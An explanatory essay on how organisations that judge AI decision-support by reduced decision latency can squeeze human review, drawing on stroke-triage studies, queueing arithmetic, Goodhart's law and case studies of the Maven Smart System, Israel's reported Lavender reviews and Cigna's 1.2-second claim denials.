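# When Latency Reduction Becomes the Success Metric for AI Decision Support

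## What decision latency is and how it can become the goal

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person can accept, change or reject. Hospitals use such systems to pick out urgent scans, and armed forces use them to propose targets. Decision latency is the time between receiving information and acting on it. It includes the software's running time, any waiting, and review time, when a person examines the recommendation. Many organisations judge a decision-support system largely by how much it reduces decision latency. Since review time is part of the total, a system can do well on that measure simply because people spend less time checking its recommendations.

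### From scan to treatment

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can remove the clot through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, which works less well the later it starts. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested an AI alert for such blockages at four Houston-area hospitals, switching it on at one hospital after another.

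Patients there went through roughly these steps. Staff took a CT scan and then a CT angiogram, which shows the arteries (data gathering). The images went to a server, where software looked for a blockage; transmission and analysis together took under five minutes on average (machine analysis). An alert went to the stroke team's phones and stayed there until someone opened it (waiting). A doctor looked at the images and weighed them against the patient's condition (human review). The team decided to treat (authorisation), then brought the patient to the treatment room and inserted the catheter (execution). The median time from hospital door to catheter was 100 minutes before the software was introduced and 88 minutes after. Adjusted for age, sex and severity, the reduction was 11 minutes.

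Business researchers have used a similar division for two decades. In *From Real-Time BI to the Real-Time Enterprise*, Polites (2006) started with a model by Hackathorn that had three parts (data, analysis and decision latency). She added action latency, the time taken to carry out the decision, and treated total latency as the sum of the four. Her "decision latency" covers mainly the human part, which is narrower than using the term for the whole path from information to action.

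The sum is exact only when each stage waits for the one before, and in hospitals the stages overlap. According to the FDA, the US regulator that cleared the software in the Houston trial, the alert goes to a specialist while the first-line provider is still reviewing the images in the usual way. In the regulatory summary that Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018) reproduces, the software notified a specialist 7.3 minutes after the scan, against 58.7 minutes under standard care, in 44 cases that it had flagged correctly. This saved 51 minutes in one stage, whereas the Houston trial of the same product found a saving of 11 minutes over the whole path. Overlap helps to explain the gap, because a saving in one stage shortens the whole path by less when other work is happening at the same time. The patients and hospitals also differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

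Faster reports do not always lead to faster treatment. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, Soun, Zolyan and colleagues (2023) found that once a Californian hospital had the tool in place, radiologists' reports arrived after 22 minutes instead of 31, but the time to treatment did not improve. The stroke team there accompanied patients to the scanner and often read the images on the spot, before any alert.

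Total time can also fall while an individual stage barely changes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 970 patients in western Sweden. The time from scan to catheter fell from 47 to 35 minutes, but the step that produced maps of blood flow in the brain became only one minute faster. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied two Catalan hospitals that send stroke patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. The time from arrival to the transfer request did not change, but treatment began 31 minutes sooner, probably because more patients had an angiogram at the first hospital and so fewer needed another scan at the second. A manager therefore can't tell from a fall in total time which stage became shorter, or whether the AI shortened it.

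### Latency, throughput and review time

Throughput, the number of decisions people complete in a given time, is easy to confuse with latency. Two teams working side by side finish twice as many one-hour tasks as one team, but each task still takes an hour.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chicago hospital's use of software that moves scans with a suspected clot in the lung to the front of the radiologists' queue. During working hours, when about 28 new exams of all kinds joined the queue each hour, the average time to report on a patient who did have a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 after the software was introduced. Shorter waits could account for this saving without faster reading, since the paper's model of the queue assumed unchanged reading speed and predicted a saving of about 30 minutes, compared with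 the 22 observed. At night and on weekends, when exams came in more slowly, the saving was under three minutes and could have been due to chance. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), a mathematical analysis of such queues, likewise finds that the software helps most where a department is busy and short of staff. Other patients in the queue may wait longer, a trade-off that *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models for departments running several of these tools at once.

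The hospital's image archive recorded when a radiologist closed a case but not when he or she opened it, so Thompson and colleagues had to estimate the reading time for each scan from the gaps between closures. A hospital with such records can measure how long patients wait for a report, but it can't directly measure how long radiologists spend reviewing scans.

Total time and review time can move in opposite directions. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, with 58 spent gathering data and 2 on judgement, and software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes.

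| | Gathering (min) | Judgement (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Reviewer gets more time | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewer gets the same time | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Reviewer gets less time | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

With ten minutes for judgement, the whole task takes 15 minutes instead of an hour, and judgement gets five times as long as before. Most people would call that better on both counts. But it ranks last of the three new arrangements under a target for total time, because a minute cut from judgement counts as much as a minute cut from gathering. The pressure to shorten judgement also grows as the software improves. Judgement made up 3 per cent of the original hour but makes up two thirds of the 15-minute version, so anyone asked for another large cut in time will look there.

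*Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (Temmen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) reports that one program took 60 seconds per angiogram and radiologists took 395. The program detected 77 per cent of the blockages in the largest arteries, while radiologists detected 86 per cent. With smaller but treatable branches included, the program detected only 52 per cent and radiologists 87. Temmen and colleagues point out that radiologists should therefore verify the program's output. Verification uses up some of the time saved, so a hospital can keep the full saving of more than five minutes only by skipping the check, which makes skipping it tempting.

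The reviewer's job also changes. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026), a review of 388 academic, military and institutional sources, describes a shift from deliberating over a decision to validating machine-generated options. Validation sounds like a smaller task, so it is easier to defend spending little time on it.

### Why organisations measure speed

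Sometimes speed is the benefit itself. An interceptor launched after the missile has landed protects nobody, however sound the decision to launch it. Speed matters nearly as directly in stroke care. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite earlier research in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner measurably improved their recovery. Their own trial detected no difference in disability after 90 days, but they thought it was too small to show one. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent of patients, and they could not readily explain why. Most decisions are less urgent. Polites quotes a 2004 estimate that only about 5 per cent of business processes are critical enough to justify real-time or near-real-time processing.

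Organisations also choose speed as a measure because it is convenient. Computers log times during ordinary work, the figures are ready the same day, and managers can use them to compare sites. Regulators and accreditors use them too. In the United States, the time from hospital door to thrombectomy counts towards a hospital's certification as a stroke centre. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual target as under 90 minutes. The federal rule for software that prioritises medical images, reprinted by FindLaw, gives "improved time to review" as its example of effective triage, though it also requires results on diagnostic accuracy. Armed forces have also set speed goals, including the one behind the US military's Maven Smart System. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the US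 Army officer Richard Farnell complains that many AI investments produce "tempo without coherence" by speeding up existing staff work before the staff have agreed on what the problem is.

Timing data can be inaccurate even when it is easy to collect. Thompson and colleagues had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 exams because the report appeared to be finished before the scan was. Staff had typed in the scan times by hand.

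Wrong decisions are much harder to count than minutes. They may be rare, they often come to light late, and people dispute them. Olive-Gadea and colleagues planned a standard accuracy analysis of their software but judged it would be biased, because many of the patients who were never transferred had no definitive diagnosis of their arteries. To establish which alerts were right, Soun and colleagues needed a neuroradiologist to verify the radiologists' reports and two more to review the complex cases, a level of checking that few organisations will pay for every week.

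### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that when central banks adopted monetary measures as targets, in most cases the measure's relationship with inflation broke down (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with generalising this into what is now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

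The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how the measure differs from the true goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. When large gaps are fairly common, the most extreme scores tend to come from cases where the measure and the goal differ greatly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and finds qualitatively the same effect when large values of both are rare. The fastest approvals in a log plausibly include large gaps, since some will be easy cases but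 others will be cases that nobody read.

The law can affect decision latency through neglect or gaming. Neglect doesn't require dishonesty. A manager who has a weekly figure for total time but none for the quality of review will put money and engineers into reducing the time, and a review that shrinks from ten minutes to two will look like an improvement. Gaming means changing the record instead of the work. For example, a clinician acknowledges an alert to stop the clock and reads it later, or a unit starts the clock late. A second measure alongside speed can expose neglect because the logged times are still accurate, but gaming makes the log inaccurate, so someone has to audit the timestamps.

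### Right and wrong recommendations

Any second measure has to separate good acceptances from bad ones. A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects (override) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance: good advice lost |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | Correct override: the error is caught |

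*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance and under-reliance in this way. An override is any rejection or dismissal of a recommendation, so it can introduce an error or prevent one. The detection rate, which uses only the bottom row, is the number of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch divided by the number of wrong recommendations they receive.

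Soun and colleagues' figures show why the acceptance rate is a poor substitute for the detection rate, the share of false alerts that a team rejects. Their tool caught 96 per cent of blockages, but only 53 per cent of its alerts were right, or roughly 45 true alerts and 40 false ones. Suppose Team A accepts all 45 true alerts and 10 false ones, while Team B accepts 35 true alerts and 20 false ones. Both teams have accepted 55 of the 85 alerts, or 65 per cent, and may have done so equally fast. But Team A's detection rate is 75 per cent and Team B's is 50 per cent, and Team B has also dismissed ten patients with a real blockage.

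Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of overreliance. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues, covers commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. Omission errors fall outside the four cells, since there was no recommendation to reject, but they can be just as serious. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people working with no system.

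A person can accept a recommendation without relying on it, as a doctor does when they had already spotted the blockage before the alert. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is likewise stricter than the four-cell table, counting over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct initial answer for wrong advice. To apply either definition, an organisation has to record the reviewer's own answer before showing the recommendation, and this extra step adds to decision latency.

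## How a speed target shaped the Maven Smart System

Armed forces measure decision latency along the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US military divides the chain into six steps, and its main AI decision-support system for targeting, the Maven Smart System, has a function at each step.

| Step | What has to happen | What the Maven Smart System does |
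|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices a possible target | Marks objects in drone and satellite images |
| Fix | Staff establish what it is and where | Combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map |
| Track | Staff follow it if it moves | Updates the map from live feeds |
| Target | Staff decide whether to strike, choose a weapon and get approval | Ranks the available weapons and passes the request up the chain of command |
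| Engage | A unit fires | Sends the order to the unit |
| Assess | Staff check the damage | Shows the aftermath and stores the assessment |

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows those detections alongside other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a strike from the user's side. A possible target appears in a yellow box on a video feed. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effects, all in the same program. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes the army's version, in which the strike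 request also goes to the chain of command for approval on the platform.

Palantir later added large language models, which answer analysts' questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, said that in the 2026 Iran war the language models were speeding up the processes that lead to a quick decision, rather than finding targets in images.

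### What leaders measured

Much of the system was developed with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. Probasco, whose report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draws on interviews and a visit to an exercise, writes that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, held the two colonels leading the project accountable for "the efficiency of targeting" instead of for software milestones. This made sense because a project can meet every milestone and still deliver something soldiers don't want, and Probasco credits Kurilla's choice with leaving developers free to change direction. But efficiency measures how much work people complete with a given amount of time and staff. It reflects the quality of targeting only if someone also counts the wrong targets, and the results that officials have publicised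 concern time, staff and volume.

The corps tested the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, held about every three months. Soldiers and developers practised finding and identifying possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. They started with simulations and worked up to live rounds. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open on the corps's base, and a Marine missile system then struck it. At a conference covered by the defence news site C4ISRNET in August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill said the "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes (more than 12 hours) in that exercise and now took under a minute.

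Neither figure is broken down by stage, so they don't show how much of the 743 minutes was spent on waiting, computing or human review. An inflatable tank in the open is also an easy case, since nobody has to work out whether it is a lawful target or whether civilians are inside. A later exercise result covers more of the kill chain. The director of the agency that ran Maven's image analysis said that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025).

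In the best-known result, Probasco reports that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. This compares an exercise with a war, in which the enemy hides and the data are often wrong or missing. Probasco also doesn't specify which aspect of performance the 20 people matched. If it was the number of targets processed, the comparison shows a very large gain in productivity but doesn't show whether the smaller team made more mistakes.

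Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. The goal is for throughput, so the time available for each decision depends on how many people share the work. Dismissing a target also counts as a decision, so a unit could meet the goal without striking more targets. But Probasco gives no test for "high-quality". Without one, a unit that can count its decisions from the system's log has no comparable way to count the good ones.

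The wartime figures are larger and harder to interpret. CSIS states that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, but it gives no baseline for the comparison. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. GZERO Media (2026) reported Manson's figures for the system's capacity, which was around 1,000 targets processed a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. These numbers can't be combined into a trend because some measure targets processed and others measure targets struck. The number of strikes also depends on the aircraft and munitions available, and planners can choose many targets before a war begins.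 In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the first day's total of 1,000 strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

### How the measures favoured certain designs

A target for how quickly detections are passed on makes it worthwhile to put everything on one screen. Stanley said the work used to take "about eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right". Each move took time and staff, so a single map improves both figures the corps publicised.

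Ranked options save an officer the time it takes to look up which aircraft are close enough and have enough fuel. They also change the officer's job from working out a plan to approving one, the same shift towards validation that Galetta and colleagues found across military and other settings. The ranking criteria therefore matter a good deal. Drawing on public demonstrations, CSIS describes practical criteria such as time, distance and fuel. It also says the platform brings in information on civilian populations, but not whether this affects the ranking.

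Digital approval reduces the number of times one person hands work to another. When Manson visited the system's developers in 2023 and 2024, they counted six points in their decision loop where a person took part. She told Hendrix that with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

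The development schedule reinforced whatever the exercises measured. MeriTalk (2024) quotes Cogbill as saying that the corps tested its algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and sent them back to the companies for changes. Developers on such a schedule soon learn whether a new version is faster, but they learn whether it makes reviewers careless only if someone designs the exercise to test for that.

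The measures explain only part of the design. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from the start, wanted a "Google Earth for war" while Google was still the project's contractor, before Palantir took over the interface. The single map came from his experience as an intelligence officer in Afghanistan, where poor record-keeping made it hard to warn troops about roadside bombs. Kurilla's measure gave the team a reason to keep removing steps once they had the map.

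### Which hand-offs had also been checks

Some hand-offs only move data. A soldier who retypes coordinates from one terminal into another slows the process and may mistype a digit, so the military loses nothing by automating the transfer. Other hand-offs bring in a second person, who may know something the first didn't and can refuse to go on. A log of elapsed time doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

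Manson describes much of Cukor's work as an effort to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations". This shortens the path to a strike, because the people who fire no longer have to wait for a product from a separate intelligence organisation. It could also remove from the process people whose job includes checking how reliable a report is. In the 18th Airborne Corps's version, intelligence analysts still reviewed the images that the software highlighted, so at least some of that check remained.

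To find out which hand-offs were worth keeping, the military would need to know how often the person at each one had sent something back or corrected it. Suppose an officer returned one strike request in 50 because the location was wrong. Removing that officer would save a few minutes on every request but let the requests with wrong locations through. If the officer had never returned a request, the military could save that time without letting more errors through. None of the published accounts of Maven gives such a count, and Manson did not tell Hendrix which three of the six points computers had taken over.

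Manson also recounts a 2001 accident in Afghanistan which shows that a check can be kept even when the hand-off it belonged to is removed. US forces were calling in a strike with a device whose battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A faster link would have delivered the wrong coordinates sooner. But anyone who compared the coordinates with a map of US positions could have stopped the strike, and the Maven Smart System shows friendly forces and targets on one map. Software could make the same comparison automatically. Designers can keep a check like this while adding almost no time, provided they have noticed that it exists.

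Small details of the display matter for the same reason. In the first trials, in Somalia, the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered and distracted the analysts. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. Analysts needed to check whether an object on someone's shoulder was a weapon, and a blob could hide it.

### Fielding AI faster

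In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, made speed an official measure for military AI in general. "Speed wins," Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He named seven "pace-setting projects" and told the department's AI office to create "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all of them, with monthly reports to his deputy. One of the seven, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In a speech that month, Hegseth said the velocity metrics would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

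Deployment velocity is how quickly new software reaches its users. Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Decision latency is measured from when information about a particular target arrives. Either can be short while the other is long. For example, the military could field a model within a week and still give commanders an hour to consider each recommendation, or spend five years on a system that gives them ten seconds. "Operational cycle time" is more ambiguous, and Hegseth doesn't define it. For Agent Network, it could mean the time a target takes to go through the kill chain or the time between software updates.

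Fast fielding can still weaken review indirectly, because testing takes time. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The 18th Airborne Corps tested its algorithms on a 90-day cycle, three times as long as his 30-day target. Reviewers also need time to learn where a model fails. Probasco reports that soldiers in the corps switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy dropping, and they could notice this because they knew how well the software normally worked. When the model changes, they have to relearn some of this.

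Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". That may be right for some uses, since an army with outdated software can lose people to an enemy with better software. But the department could check that judgement only by measuring both risks. The strategy calls for metrics on usage and "mission impact", and funding will largely depend on them. Mission impact could include mistaken strikes if the AI office defines it that way, but the public text does not require the department to measure how often people catch wrong recommendations. Usage is much easier to report. A Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

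### Whether speed has cost rigour

Probasco calls the old process manual and inefficient, with room for mistakes at every stage from gathering data to authorising the strike. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is only his estimate, and he has an interest in the project's reputation. If it is roughly right, analysts' time was split much like the hypothetical hour described earlier, and software could give them more time to think while still speeding up the decision.

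The manual process also missed a lot. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched some of the footage. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. In Somalia, Manson reports, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. The manual process applied no rigour to unwatched video, which can contain civilians as well as fighters. The new system could also make mistakes easier to investigate. People familiar with it told Manson that it tags every piece of data, so others can trace a decision afterwards.

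CSIS states that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its reason is that people use the interface to assign tasks and validate the AI's object labels. But validation protects quality only if those people catch mistakes. CSIS doesn't report the share of mistakes they catch, the review time per target, or the share of strikes that hit the wrong target before and after the system arrived, which would help show whether they do. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders can't judge whether the military vets its faster decisions adequately unless it discloses how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to corroborate each target.

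The public evidence about the reviewers is mostly anecdotal. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He is only one person, and the recommendations may all have been right. Still, under CSIS's argument, his clicks would count as human validation. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026, months after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets. CSIS has described how a faster process could remain rigorous, but nobody has published the data that would show whether it did.

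### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One attempt to examine outcomes comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (November 2026) uses the group's records to study US strikes in Somalia, where Project Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. It makes a simple comparison between a two-year period before that arrival and one after it. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version Airwars published with The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

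| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike is less certain, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a difference of this size could be due to chance. This matters for any measure of throughput, because a military that strikes more than twice as often with the same rate of error will kill more than twice as many civilians, even though each decision is as good as before.

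Maven may have contributed little to either change. In March 2017 President Trump declared Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for a strike from near certainty that no civilians would be harmed to reasonable certainty. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The rise in strikes also began before Maven arrived in December 2017. Amnesty counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, the Mail & Guardian reported.

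Even after that, the software may have had little influence. Manson reports that the first algorithms in Somalia worked badly and that analysts quickly stopped using them, until the project sent someone to help. According to Bot Mutiny, her book puts the accuracy of the first models below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on video from there. The trial also used early computer vision, years before the ranked options and language models of today's Maven Smart System.

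The Airwars data are therefore weak evidence that AI caused civilian deaths, and no evidence that it protected civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but The Intercept found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If it did so for Somalia, researchers could compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, from the same months and under the same rules.

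## How much time is left to review each decision

A target for throughput also limits review time, because each reviewer has only 3,600 seconds in an hour to divide among the decisions.

seconds per review = (reviewers × 3,600 × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ (decisions per hour × reviews per decision)

Suppose 20 reviewers have to complete 1,000 decisions an hour, the rate that US Army leaders set as a goal.

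| Reviews per decision | Share of time spent reviewing | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 72 seconds |
| One | 80% | 58 seconds |
| Two | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Two | 80% | 29 seconds |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe how any army unit works. Planners can also use the formula to calculate how many reviewers they need. If they think each decision deserves five minutes of one person's attention, 1,000 decisions an hour would take 84 reviewers working without pause, or 105 who spent 80 per cent of their time reviewing.

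### Why reviewers can't use the whole hour

The 20 reviewers could spend 72 seconds on each case only if cases arrived at even intervals and every review took the same time. In practice, reviewers sometimes have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for the next busy spell. Unless reviews average less than 72 seconds, the queue from a busy spell never clears.

For one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and review times that vary widely, a standard formula gives the average wait:

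average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

If a review takes a minute on average, a case waits one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 per cent, 19 minutes at 95 per cent and 99 minutes at 99 per cent. Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because whoever is free takes the next case, but they still climb steeply as reviewers approach being busy all the time. The table applies the team version of the formula to 20 reviewers and 1,000 decisions an hour.

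| Average review | Busy share | Average wait | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 seconds | 80% | 4 seconds | 1 |
| 68 seconds | 95% | 52 seconds | 14 |
| 71 seconds | 99% | 5.6 minutes | 94 |

The last column is calculated using Little's law, under which the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With 16.7 cases arriving a minute and an average wait of 5.6 minutes, about 94 cases are waiting.

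When reviewers take 13 seconds longer over each case, decision latency rises by more than five minutes. A manager who sees only the total may conclude that the reviewers have become very slow and tell them to hurry. But adding two reviewers would cut the average wait to about 17 seconds without changing the reviews.

### Why review is the next thing to cut

Extra staff can shorten the queue, but each review still takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computer programs, shows how much this review time limits the overall speedup once the software is fast. If a share *p* of a task becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*) times faster.

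Suppose a decision takes 12 minutes of data handling and analysis and 72 seconds of review, with no waiting. If software makes the first part 100 times faster, the total falls from 792 seconds to 79, and review makes up 91 per cent of it. Making the software another ten times faster would save about six seconds, while halving the review would save 36. Even infinitely fast software could make the whole decision only 11 times faster, so a team with a more ambitious target would have to shorten or drop the review.

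In a 2021 book, "Brigadier General Y.S." called for a machine that could generate thousands of targets in the heat of a war, and so resolve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. The Israeli magazine +972 later identified Y.S. as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, in an article whose opening appears in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024).

### The argument that human delay degrades fast systems

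Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, develop the argument in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt can't keep up, so they hide some in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras argue that the growing number of sensors and autonomous weapons will demand more decisions, faster. A person who takes too long holds up machines that depend on one another. By the time an approval arrives, the situation has changed, so the next decision relies on older information and the delays compound. They expect reviewers who can't slow the flow to clear the backlog by bundling many recommendations into one approval, accepting recommendations without the required checks, or changing the system's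 settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. In each case, the military could still claim that a human was in control, although the machine was in effect deciding. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

The essay does not measure how much harm a given delay causes. It limits its claim to high-intensity warfare and says that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings. The argument is strongest where an enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile. Where commanders or managers set the pace, they could also reduce the number of decisions or add reviewers. All three predicted behaviours have close parallels in systems already in use, but an enemy's speed did not clearly force the behaviour in any of these cases.

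### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

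The 20-second figure is an officer's own estimate, and nobody has published a log to compare it with. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 named none of its sources and said it could not verify their accounts.

An officer whom Hill and Gerras quote said he handled "dozens" of targets a day in this way and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". If he handled 60 at 20 seconds each, the reviews took 20 minutes a day. Five minutes each would have taken five hours, so unless other duties filled the day, lack of time doesn't explain such short checks.

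The sources gave other reasons. Fortune reported that they told +972 the list was very long and most people on it were of low importance. An officer quoted by Ynet said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". Another said 36,000 more were waiting. One person could review 36,000 targets in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. These accounts support Hill and Gerras's prediction that people facing a long queue will defer to the machine. But the pressure they describe came from the officers' own side, which could have asked for fewer targets.

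The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed the description of the system, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said the database is not a list of people approved for attack, that analysts must independently verify every target, and that each target needs its own assessment of military advantage and expected harm to civilians. The IDF did not say in its reply how long a review takes. It mostly described what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to a use of AI "more about speed than accuracy", but also that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the IDF's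 systems.

### 1.2 seconds for an insurance claim

The shortest published review time comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx process ("procedure to diagnosis") compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors for denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, which is the bundling that Hill and Gerras describe. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. The average comes from company records, so it is more reliable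 than an officer's recollection, although the article doesn't explain how Cigna calculated it.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple code-matching that involves no AI or algorithm. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims subject to it. It said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with another code. The 94 per cent doesn't affect the 1.2-second average, which covers only denials, and the statement includes no other figure for review time.

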